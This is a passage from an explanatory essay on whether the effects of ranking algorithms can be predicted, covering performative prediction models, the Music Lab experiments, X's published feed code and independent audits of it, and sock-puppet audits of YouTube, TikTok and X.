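In world A the gap to 0.4 halves each year, so an observer who knows that the theorem's condition holds can forecast the long run without knowing where the district started. In the other world the gap changes sign and grows by a fifth each year, until the swings hit a limit because a dropout rate cannot fall below zero. The ninth retraining gives a forecast of 0 and the tenth gives 0.88. The district then alternates between these two forecasts forever, and 88% of students drop out in the years when it predicts that nobody will.

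The district keeps getting its forecasts wrong, yet an official who knew the formula could have worked out the whole sequence in advance. So when people's response is known and only one institution is involved, the effects can be calculated even if they never settle.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the theorem can fail if any one of its conditions is dropped. If the loss is a straight line in $\theta$, for instance, retraining can jump between the two ends of the permitted range however weakly people respond. The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem generally does not cover a network that ranks a feed. A stable model is also not necessarily a good one. In world A, the stable forecast of 0.4 had a larger error than the forecast of zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the owner of such a model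 never finds a reason to doubt it in the data it produces.

### Several models learning at once

Most populations live under more than one model. Hedge funds, for example, forecast the same prices and move them by trading on the forecasts. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study a system of this kind in which nothing about the response is hidden. With $n$ learners, the outcome is

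$$y=\Big\langle\theta^0-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\theta^i,\;x\Big\rangle+x_0$$

Here $x$ is a list of features, such as economic indicators, and $\theta^i$ lists the weights learner $i$ gives them. The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. $\theta^0$ describes the outcome without any learners, and $x_0$ is noise. $\lambda_i$ is learner $i$'s influence, which for a hedge fund might be its capital. Because of the minus sign, the outcome moves away from the learners' combined predictions. In every round, each learner shifts its weights in the direction that would have reduced its error, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

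Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the learners converge to the one stable set of models if their learning rates are small enough. Here, that set also has the smallest total error. But for any fixed learning rate that the learners share, the system is chaotic once their collective influence $L=\sum_i\lambda_i$ exceeds a threshold. A single learner with enough influence can exceed it alone. Adding learners also raises $L$, so a smaller learning rate only delays chaos unless the rate keeps falling as the number of learners grows.

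The proof looks at learners who begin with identical models and use two features. One number then describes them all, the weight $p$ on the first feature, and it follows the rule

$$p_{t+1}=\frac{p_t}{p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{a(p_t-c)}}$$

where $c$ is the stable weight and $a$ grows with both the learning rate and the collective influence. In the example that Piliouras and Yu simulate, $c=0.7$ and $a=20\eta(1+L)$. With $L=14$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight settles at 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05 it never does.

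In the second case, if the starting weight is 0.20, the next five weights are 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. If it is 0.21, they are similar, at 0.998, 0.827, 0.417, 0.980 and 0.427. After 21 updates, however, one weight is 0.68 and the other is 0.30. By then, an observer who knew the rule perfectly but had measured the starting weight with an error of 0.01 would have a useless forecast.

The theorem establishes Li–Yorke chaos, a property that the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke introduced in 1975. A system has this property if there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come as close together as you like and then move apart by more than some fixed distance. The gap between two such paths never settles at any value.

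This limits prediction less than the word "chaos" suggests. The rule is deterministic, so an observer who knew the exact starting point could calculate every later step, and one with a good measurement can forecast a few steps ahead. The definition does not require typical starting points to belong to the set, and some systems meet it even though almost every path ends in a regular cycle. Piliouras and Yu write that small disturbances grow exponentially once the threshold is passed. The definition does not support a claim that strong, though their simulated paths do look erratic, including when the learners work from noisy samples.

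Averages can survive as well. If one takes logarithms of the odds $p/(1-p)$ in the rule above and adds up $T$ rounds, the average weight comes out as

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}p_t=c+\frac{1}{aT}\left(\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}-\ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}\right)$$

The odds stay within fixed limits, so the last term shrinks towards zero and the average approaches 0.7 from every starting point strictly between 0 and 1. Over the 21 rounds just described, the two paths average 0.69 and 0.70, although they end far apart. Someone could therefore use the equation to find the typical weight over a year, but not the weight on a particular day, which they would need in order to trade that day. So even when people's responses are fully specified, whether an effect can be calculated may depend on which effect it is.

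### Rerunning history with real listeners

These models describe how a population responds to an algorithm, but people also respond to one another. A researcher would have to repeat the process several times from the same starting point to find out whether a known rule and a known kind of population always produce the same outcome. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab.

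The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands, and 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website popular with American teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it. The researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. They assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 visitors each, in which visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and zero downloads.

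Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, sorted by the number of downloads in that world. This sorting rule is about as transparent as a ranking algorithm can be. It has no learned parameters, and a visitor could have worked it out by looking at the page.

The eight worlds still produced different hits. In the sorted version, a song's share of all downloads differed by about 1.3 percentage points between two worlds, according to *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), when the average song's share was only 2.1%. The difference between random halves of the independent group was about 0.4 points. Appeal still had some effect, since songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly in the worlds and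 those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability inherent, because indistinguishable groups of people choosing from the same songs reached different outcomes. But the groups were indistinguishable only as groups. They consisted of different individuals, and the experiment cannot rule out that somebody who knew each visitor's taste, mood and time of arrival might have been able to predict which song would win. It does show that knowing the rule, the songs and the population's general preferences was not enough, and a forecaster of social effects will hardly ever know more about people than their general preferences.

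### Why early luck lasts

Krumme and colleagues went back to the Music Lab data and built a model of how visitors chose. A visitor first picks a song to try, then decides whether to download it. In the form in which Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) present it in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, the probability that a visitor tries song $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{v_i\,(a_i+d_i)}{\sum_j v_j\,(a_j+d_j)}$$

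where $a_i$ is the appeal of the song's title and band name, $d_i$ is its downloads so far, and $v_i$ is the visibility of its current place on the page. Having tried the song, the visitor downloads it with a probability that reflects its quality. Other people's choices affect only the first step. Krumme and colleagues found no sign that the download counts changed what visitors thought of a song once they had heard it.

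The model reproduces the experiment's statistics well. For the sorted version, it gives a typical difference between worlds of 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 in the experiment. One constant, the weight of appeal relative to downloads, was fitted to these results, so the match is not an independent test. But the model comes close to a full description of the algorithm combined with a full statistical description of how people respond to it, and it still predicts only the likely spread of outcomes, not the winner in any particular world.

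A simpler case shows why. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every newcomer downloads one of them with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. The first newcomer raises one song's share to two thirds, which makes the second newcomer more likely to choose the same song. As downloads accumulate, each new one changes the shares less, and the shares settle. Mathematicians have proved that in this process, called a Pólya urn, a song's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Outcomes that depend in this way on the order of early events are called path dependent.

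More data from before the launch would not help predict the outcome here, but early results would. If one song gets 70 of the first 100 new downloads, there is a 95% probability that its final share will be between about 60% and 78%. This forecast becomes possible once chance has largely determined the outcome, and by then the effect is already under way.

In ordinary sampling, chance differences shrink as the sample grows. Krumme and colleagues simulated worlds with 100,000 listens instead of about 2,500. Without social influence, the differences between worlds fell to about 1% of their earlier size. With social influence, they fell only from 1.2 points to about 0.8. On a platform with this kind of social influence, having more users would not by itself make the outcome more certain.

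### What stayed predictable

Although nobody could have named the hits in advance, the experiment produced strong regularities. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) measures inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share and approaches 1 if one song has everything. It was about 0.2 in the independent groups, between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds with the grid, and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds with the sorted list. Every sorted world was more unequal than every grid world because each visitor had almost a 50% chance of listening to the most popular song when it was at the top of a list, and about a 20% chance in the grid.

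Salganik and Watts then repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality was about the same as before, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of mostly young Americans, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Changing the page from a grid to a list had greatly increased inequality but left the songs' average ranks almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.93. So somebody could have used knowledge of the page design to predict how unequal the market would be, and knowledge of the audience to predict which songs would tend to do well, averaged over many worlds.

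A real forecaster gets only one world, and knowing the independent group's choices improved forecasts for a single world surprisingly little. Salganik and Watts compared forecasts of each song's share based on those choices with forecasts that assumed all songs would do equally well. Using the choices cut the error by 16% for the younger audience and 38% for the older one. Results from a world with the other audience were practically useless, cutting the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other.

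False information can also become true. *Leading the Herd astray* reports another experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which the site showed the popularity ranking in reverse, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the hits. Most songs then moved towards their false positions. The very best eventually recovered, according to the summary in Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*.

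Epstein and colleagues also repeated the original design with pictures instead of music. Their site showed AI-generated hybrids of two animals, and 549 people voted for their favourites in 16 separate worlds. Votes were again more unequal and less predictable where people could see earlier votes. Voters in some of those worlds developed a distinctive taste for underwater creatures without eyes, noses or heads. The evidence is weaker than Music Lab's, because there were only about 34 voters per world and the team changed its planned measure of unpredictability after finding that many pictures appeared in only some worlds. Epstein and colleagues also describe another team's experiment that found no effect of social influence. It used only ten songs in a supervised laboratory, where participants could try every song and did not need other people's opinions as a guide.

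Abeliuk and colleagues tested how much of the unpredictability comes from seeing other people's choices and how much comes from the ranking. They used ten science news stories and 1,621 readers, again in 16 worlds. Some worlds ranked stories by how many recommendations they had received. Others ranked them by quality, estimated as the share of readers who recommended a story after opening it. Readers saw bars showing each story's popularity in both cases, but ranking by quality produced significantly more similar outcomes across worlds. The researchers conclude that whether social influence makes a market unpredictable depends on how a site uses it.

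That result came partly from the experiment's design. The researchers estimated quality by pooling readers' behaviour from all 16 worlds, so at any moment the worlds that ranked by quality showed their stories in the same order, while each world that ranked by popularity had its own order. A real platform has no parallel worlds to pool. Still, the two ranking rules give a reason to expect a difference. A story at the top of a popularity ranking gets more readers, and therefore more recommendations, which keep it there. Ranking by quality doesn't create this feedback, because extra readers do not raise the share who recommend a story. An outsider who knew only the ranking code could have predicted which market would be harder to forecast, but could not have forecast either one.

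## What did publishing the code of X's feed reveal?

Outsiders can't work out a commercial feed's ranking rule by looking at the page, the way visitors to Music Lab could, so they depend on what the company publishes. X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking system, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It has done so several times since March 2023, and the contents varied greatly between releases.

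### The releases from 2023 to 2026

The March 2023 release covered most stages of the "For You" feed. It included code for training the ranking model, but Twitter withheld the real training data and suggested using simulated data instead. *Awesome Twitter Algo* (Brigadir and Boykis, 2023), an annotated guide to the release, lists other omissions, including much of the software that prepares the model's inputs, all but seven of the configuration files, and a large part of the trust and safety code, which detects posts that break the rules.

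The code did not contain the engagement weights either. Staff change them often, so Twitter stores them separately, and it published them in a documentation file in a second repository. In his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan calls this formula the most important thing that Twitter revealed, and the first of its kind from a major platform. Twitter revised the file within days:

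| Predicted action | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | 75 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 | 12 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Asking to see less, muting or blocking | −74 | −74 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −369 |

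Twitter's revision of its ranking weights explains why press accounts disagree about whether a reply was worth 27 likes or 27 reposts. In the first version, which Brigadir and Boykis copied from Twitter's file, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts or 54 likes. In the revised version, which appears in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, it counted as much as 13.5 reposts or 27 likes. Landian News reports that Twitter's engineers described the first version as left over from the time of Jack Dorsey, a former chief executive, which would mean the official documentation was already out of date when it was published.

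Social Media Today (2023) repeated another list, which gave likes a boost of 30, reposts 20 and replies 1, so replies seemed to matter least. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, warned that some numbers circulating as ranking parameters belonged to a search tool that fetches candidate posts. The list probably came from that tool.

The company updated this repository in July 2023 and then barely changed it until September 2025, when it added 65,319 lines in a single batch. The new code could attach labels from Grok to each post, such as spam, violent or low quality. It also listed 30 engagement weights, all set to zero by default because the running system gets the real values from elsewhere.

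In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. The documentation, quoted by PPC Land, says X removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and now relies on a Grok-based model that uses each user's past engagement. Engadget reports that X withheld the engagement weights "for security reasons", although it had published such weights in 2023. Both the old and new formulas used predictions of engagement, although a doctoral researcher told Engadget that the old one counted actual likes and shares. The main change was that a learned model now does work that engineers' rules used to do.

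An update in May 2026 added a ranking model that people could run. According to *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), it was a 3-gigabyte toy model with two layers, and X did not release the parameters of the production model.

X published much more of the feed's code on 13 August 2026. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, describes a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before, with the parameters that weight different signals and the systems that filter posts. Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Russian for "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") also describes working engagement weights and the code that determines whether a stranger will see a post. X also introduced a tool that shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach, according to Hutchinson's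 (2026) *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. Some researchers had seen the code before its release, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*.

The August release was still incomplete. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists as missing the trained parameters of the live ranking model, the prompts X's software uses to label posts, the advertising auction and several severity cut-offs, which X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker. If the guide is right, though, they can run only the ranker's design, without the numbers it has learned from X's users.

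### Tracing a post backwards

In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer published a systematic audit of the code in the older repository, as it stood after the September 2025 update. Such audits are very rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms in which only one study had inspected source code, and that study was not about a recommender system.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards. They listed the components that X described as live or new, started at the code that assembles the timeline, and followed each decision back to the software and data behind it. They set aside any code that the running product never reaches. Where the trail left the release, because it led to an unpublished model, service, list or setting, they recorded a dead end. They also sorted components into four tiers:

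| Tier | What an auditor can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | Exactly what the component does | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from strangers |
| III. Interface only | That a decision occurs and what comes out, but not how | The component that attaches Grok's labels |
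| IV. Opaque | Only that something with this name exists | The list of "evergreen" posts |

An example shows how the tiers combine. A user who pays for a blue checkmark writes a reply, and X's system scores it for a reader who does not follow that user. Software that merges about 35 sources finds the reply, using settings that X keeps outside the code. Fixed rules then check that the reply is less than 48 hours old and that the reader has not already seen it. Next, outside services supply the author's verification status and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. An unpublished model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the system adds up these predictions using unpublished weights. If X uses the default values, the system then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the reader does not follow its author, which leaves 56.25% of the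 original score. An auditor can therefore check the age limit exactly, but can find out almost nothing about the predictions that mostly determine the reply's rank.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the code that runs depends on something missing from the release. The missing parts include both ranking models, the real engagement weights, the definitions of Grok's labels, and the switches that determine which components operate. The release also doesn't show how evergreen posts are chosen or who chooses them. X can give these posts extra routes into people's feeds, including across national borders, but the routes are off by default, so an auditor cannot tell whether X uses them.

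The code shows that Grok may label a post "slop" or "low quality", but not what criteria it uses or how often it is wrong. Bekavac and Mayer warn against guessing definitions from names, citing Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which has a "safety blocklist" that includes the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Some of the released code was no longer in use. Files left over from 2023 refer to 36 settings that no longer exist in the repository, including a filter against links to competitors and a rule that helped paying users reach strangers. If the auditors had not checked which code the running product uses, they would have reported these settings as more things X was keeping secret, or as things X still does.

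Even if X published Grok and its prompts, an auditor who ran them could get different labels from the ones that affected the feed. Unlike a conventional classifier, a language model may give different answers when run twice on the same post. X labels each post once and stores the result, so the auditor would also need the stored labels.

Bekavac and Mayer examined X's older repository, not the one it opened in January 2026, because they had already begun and X's help pages still pointed to the older one. Their 13 dead ends are therefore not a list of what the August release lacks. For example, X has since published engagement weights for the new system, but apparently not the trained parameters of its ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer also could not observe the live service, so they can describe what the code would do but not which parts X was using.

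### What outsiders learned

Despite the omissions, people outside the company learned things that X had not advertised. Twitter promised priority for replies on the page for its paid subscription but did not mention any boost for ordinary posts. The code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for others. It also contained a filter that could remove links to competing sites from strangers' posts. In its description of the older repository, X also lists protecting revenue among the aims of its visibility filters, along with legal compliance and user trust.

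Successive versions of the code also show how the design changed. In the 2025 code, the multipliers for subscribers were gone or no longer ran, but verification was now an input to the ranking model. Anyone could read the multiplier of 4 in the 2023 code, but any advantage subscribers had in 2025 was in the learned parameters of a model that X had not published.

Outsiders could also use the code to check rumours and official claims. After early reports that Twitter was suppressing posts about Ukraine, Messing read the relevant code and found that it belonged to Spaces, the company's audio product, and probably concerned only misinformation. In the 2025 code, Grok can label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment beside it, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that used it. They also found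 that, with logging turned on, the system could record how many posts with each label it had shown a particular user. Outsiders could not tell from the published code whether unpublished systems used those logs.

In 2023, Musk promised that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that substantial improvements would appear in the public code. The repository received two substantive updates over the following two and a half years.

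One discovery from the first release shows how hard it can be to infer what a company does from its code. Readers found that Twitter labelled posts by Elon Musk and by prominent Democrats and Republicans so that it could count how often the feed served them. Twitter deleted this code about two hours after publishing it. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, treats the code as evidence of a preference for Musk's posts. Brigadir and Boykis say that it only collected statistics for tests of new features and did not affect recommendations directly. Messing agrees that these were statistics, but points out that they could still have shaped the feed if managers consulted them when deciding which features to launch. Readers can't tell from the code whether managers did so.

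Bekavac and Mayer conclude only that the release shows auditors where to look, which seems right. A researcher with legal access to X's data can ask for the scores of matched posts with verification switched on and off, rather than asking in general whether X favours people who pay. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more critical. He told Engadget that releases like the one in January give a "pretense" of transparency because nobody can use them for real oversight. The Ukraine rumour and the political labels are counterexamples, although both are small questions about what particular pieces of code do.

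### A higher score is not a larger audience

X's published code leaves out two kinds of information needed to forecast what its feed does to people. The first is information X holds, such as trained parameters, prompts and settings. X could release most of this, and the August release included some of it. The second is information about readers and other people's posts, which is needed to predict what happens because of a post's score. Fuller releases cannot provide this information.

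The published code multiplies the scores of paying users' posts by two to four. Narayanan writes for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it would be "completely incorrect" to conclude that these posts get two to four times as many readers. The increase could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post.

To see why, suppose that a reader looks at only three posts before closing the app, and that the best three from other people score 10, 8 and 6. These numbers are invented. A paying stranger's post gets its score doubled:

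| Score without the boost | Score with the boost | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | The reader misses it either way |
| 3.5 | 7 | It goes from unseen to third place |
| 12 | 24 | It was first already |

The same multiplier brings one post into view but doesn't change whether the other two are seen. If the other three authors also pay and get the same boost, their scores become 20, 16 and 12, and the post with 7 is again ranked too low to be seen. The value of a subscription therefore depends partly on how many other people have bought one, and that number is not in the code.

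Someone with every parameter and all of X's data could calculate this sum for every reader at a given moment, but the results would be different a minute later. Messing notes that as a post collects reactions, live data on them come to dominate the model's predictions, so the first few minutes strongly affect who sees the post afterwards. A boost that shows a post to a few more people early on may bring a like or reply that raises its score for the next readers, or it may bring nothing. Hits in Music Lab were unpredictable because they depended on early events in the same way, but X's ranking also adjusts to each reader.

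Narayanan thinks only Twitter could know how much reach the boost brought, and only if it had run an experiment. That knowledge would come from observing users, not from owning the code. Bekavac and Mayer propose comparing scores with verification on and off. This test would close a disclosure gap, but it would measure a change in score rather than in reach. Reach is only exposure, so even measuring it would not show whether anyone's opinions changed.

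In one respect, studying the feedback between readers and the algorithm became harder in 2023. Messing complained that while Twitter was releasing its code, it was charging researchers about $500,000 a year for the data they needed to audit the algorithm. A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Whatever its motive, the company had published the part of the system that is least useful for understanding its effects.

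### When authors read the rules

Publishing a ranking rule can also change the feed that the rule describes, because authors may write differently once they know what it rewards. Computer scientists study this under the name strategic classification. In the standard model, an institution announces a rule $f$, where $f(x)=1$ if someone with features $x$ gets what they want and 0 if not. Changing features from $x$ to $x'$ costs $c(x,x')$, and success is worth $v$. Each person then chooses the $x'$ that makes

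$$v\,f(x')-c(x,x')$$

as large as possible. In other words, people alter their features when the gain is greater than the cost, and otherwise leave them alone. This is a special case of performative prediction in which $D(\theta)$ describes people's features after they have adjusted to the model.

In a hypothetical feed, a post reaches strangers only if it draws at least 10 replies per thousand views. Reaching strangers gives an author 6 units of benefit, and each extra reply per thousand takes away 2 through effort and annoyed followers. An author whose posts naturally draw 8 replies loses 4 units by getting to 10 and still comes out ahead, but one whose posts draw 6 would lose 8, more than the benefit. The break-even point is 7, so once authors know the rule, everyone who would naturally get between 7 and 10 aims for exactly 10, and the reply rate no longer distinguishes them from authors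 whose posts naturally draw that many.

The company can respond by raising the threshold to 13 replies. Only authors who would naturally get 10 or more will then find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so the company admits the people it originally wanted. But authors who would naturally get between 10 and 13 must now fish for replies too, and for an author at 10, the effort cancels out the whole benefit.

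In the model, openness has one benefit, since anyone who knows the threshold can predict that posts will pile up just above it. Predicting how many posts will do so also requires knowing how much authors value reach and what they lose by baiting. In a real feed, the number also depends on what everybody else does, because space at the top is limited.

People began sharing advice on gaming X's feed as soon as the code was released in January 2026. Engadget found a post with more than 350,000 views that told users X would reward people who "conversate". Others recommended video or sticking to one niche. Thickstun said that nobody could have drawn those conclusions from what X had released. But people can still respond to a rule they have misunderstood, and then even an observer who understands the rule perfectly will predict the wrong response.

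The August release gave advisers real numbers. Malk's *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* told readers that sharing a link was "worth 40x a like" and that people were invisible because they still optimised for likes. Two weeks later, Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026) explained to musicians and marketers what the code meant for video, replies and links.

Comparing the weights for other actions with the weight for a like is misleading because each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of the action. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives later weights of 20 for copying a link and 0.708 for a like. Suppose a reader has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link. Liking then adds about 0.035 to the post's score and link copying adds only 0.010, even though link copying has a weight about 28 times as large. An author who gave up likes to get more copied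 links could easily end up with a lower score.

These threads are evidence that people were teaching one another how to respond. They are weaker evidence of how people responded, since view counts do not show how many people changed what they posted, or whether doing so helped them. People also tried to attract replies long before X published any weights. Brigadir and Boykis mention a 2023 draft security notice that cited the code in describing how a coordinated group could suppress an account by blocking, muting and unfollowing it, but they add that people had discussed this attack before the release.

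Narayanan does not think gaming is an argument against transparency in principle, because companies can detect it and make their algorithms harder to exploit. X appears to be trying to do this. Mick, who posts advice for creators and uses the AI model Claude to help read each release, reported after 24 November 2026 that X had added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, a post labelled as reply bait gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active, because the last switch was not in the public code.

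Such countermeasures make published rules outdated. In August the penalty for a predicted "not interested" was 43.2. According to Mick, X raised it to 47.52 in late September, 52.272 in mid-October, 53.07 in early November and then 55.72, an increase of 29% in under four months. Mick's advice also changed. Earlier in November, X's spam test had treated an author's quick answers to replies as suspect, but after the latest update it no longer did.

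## What do audits of recommendations show about what people are exposed to?

In an exposure audit, researchers record the posts or videos that a recommender system shows to particular accounts, which they can do without the platform's code. These audits fill a gap left by X's code releases, because one cannot tell from a post's score how many people will see it.

Many auditors use sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. A researcher controls everything a puppet does, so she can change one thing, such as its location, and attribute a consistent difference in its feed to that change. But puppets may not behave like people. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) warns that without a benchmark against real users, researchers can't tell whether an effect found with puppets exists outside the experiment.

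Real users can also donate their data, for example by requesting their viewing history from a platform under European privacy law. A YouTube history shows what someone watched but not what else the site offered. Browser extensions can record both, but *Systematic review*, which covers research on YouTube and problematic content, found only two recent studies that had used them. But with real users, it is hard to tell whether a partisan feed comes from the algorithm or from the user's earlier choices.

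The difficulty is that the system and the user produce exposure together. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, describe this as a loop with two steps:

$$Z_t\sim\mathcal{A}(S,H_{t-1}),\qquad B_t\sim\pi(Z_t)$$

The platform's algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ picks an item $Z_t$ using the account's profile $S$ (such as age and location) and its history $H_{t-1}$. The user then reacts with $B_t$, such as a like or no response, according to their own rule of behaviour $\pi$. The item and the reaction are added to the history, and the process repeats. Anyone who programs a sock puppet has to decide how it behaves, and even an auditor who knew $\mathcal{A}$ perfectly would have to do the same for her simulated users.

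*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit in which TikTok amplified some interests more than others, even though the bots reacted to matching videos in the same way. Each bot rewatched and liked every video that matched its assigned interest, and followed the video's creator. For bots assigned to gaming, TikTok began to show many more matching videos after about 66 videos on average, and 67% of everything they saw was about gaming. For bots assigned to food, the increase came after about 140 videos, and 52% of what they saw was about food.

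### Do YouTube's recommendations lead to extremes?

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers step by step towards extremism. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) tested this with 100,000 sock puppets. Each puppet watched 100 videos of one political slant, for 30 seconds each, and then followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

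For puppets trained on very right-wing videos, the share of very right-wing recommendations was 70% above its starting level after one step and 37% above it after twenty. There was no such growth for very left-wing puppets. Across all puppets, recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% to 2.5% over the first ten steps, and 36% of puppets received at least one. The videos hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average for very right-wing puppets moved from 0.77 to 0.79. The audit therefore found some drift towards partisan and problematic material, but little sign of a steady move into extremism.

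Haroon and colleagues' puppets always followed YouTube's recommendations, which real viewers don't do. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) added a comparison with real viewers' choices. The study took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users and deliberately included many people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One bot then copied the real person's next 60 choices. The other three switched to following recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the homepage.

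On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In another experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to a centrist's history. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's, although a few far-right videos remained on the homepage.

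The two audits seem to disagree because they make different comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the videos a man chooses are far-right. A bot starts with his watch history and then only follows recommendations, and it gets 15% far-right videos at first and 20% later. Its exposure has risen by a third since the start, which is the comparison Haroon and colleagues made. But it is still half of what the man chooses for himself, which is the comparison Hosseinmardi and colleagues made.

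The simulated users also differed. Haroon and colleagues trained each puppet on political videos of a single slant, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled real users' histories, only about 1% of which were mainly far-right. Haroon's team also rated each video by the politics of the Twitter users who shared it, while Hosseinmardi's team gave every video on a channel the same rating. Such choices may even affect which way a platform appears to lean. Haroon's team saw signs of a right-wing bias, but *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, reported a left-leaning one.

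Hosseinmardi and colleagues have the better design for testing whether recommendations are more extreme than what people choose. But they overstate their result when they call the gap between the two paths the user's "preference", because the real user's path already included recommended videos. Such videos account for over 70% of viewing on YouTube, according to a figure that Haroon and colleagues cite. The experiment compares people who choose for themselves with bots that always follow recommendations. It can't show what the same people would have watched if YouTube had no recommendations, or whether years of recommendations had helped form their tastes.

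### X and TikTok during the 2024 election

For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 sock puppet accounts on X from early October to mid-November 2024 and collected 9.79 million tweets. They split the accounts into four groups of thirty, which followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced mix, or nobody. None of the accounts liked, clicked on or replied to anything, because the team wanted to see what X recommends before a user reacts.

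The puppets that followed nobody resembled new users, and their feeds leaned right. Among the 20 accounts they saw most, right-leaning ones made up 30% of exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. The feeds of partisan puppets reinforced their political leaning. Compared with balanced puppets, left-leaning puppets saw more of left-wing commentators and less of Elon Musk, and right-leaning puppets saw the opposite. The exposure measure rests partly on an assumption, because Ye and colleagues gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed, based on research about how views are distributed on TikTok and YouTube.

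X's software can give right-leaning accounts more visibility without favouring right-wing views. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, analysed feeds from 806 real users in February 2023, a month before Twitter published its code. For each user, they had the algorithmic and chronological feeds from the same moment. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the algorithmic feed, even among Democrats. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification, how agitating an account's posts were and whether Musk had replied to or reposted them.

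A feed can lean right without any political term in its formula if right-leaning authors more often post what the formula rewards. Someone who searched the code for political bias could find none and still be wrong about what users would see. Musk's attention is a less convincing explanation of the skew, because he may choose whom to reply to for political reasons. In that case, controlling for his replies removes part of the political skew without showing that it has a nonpolitical cause.

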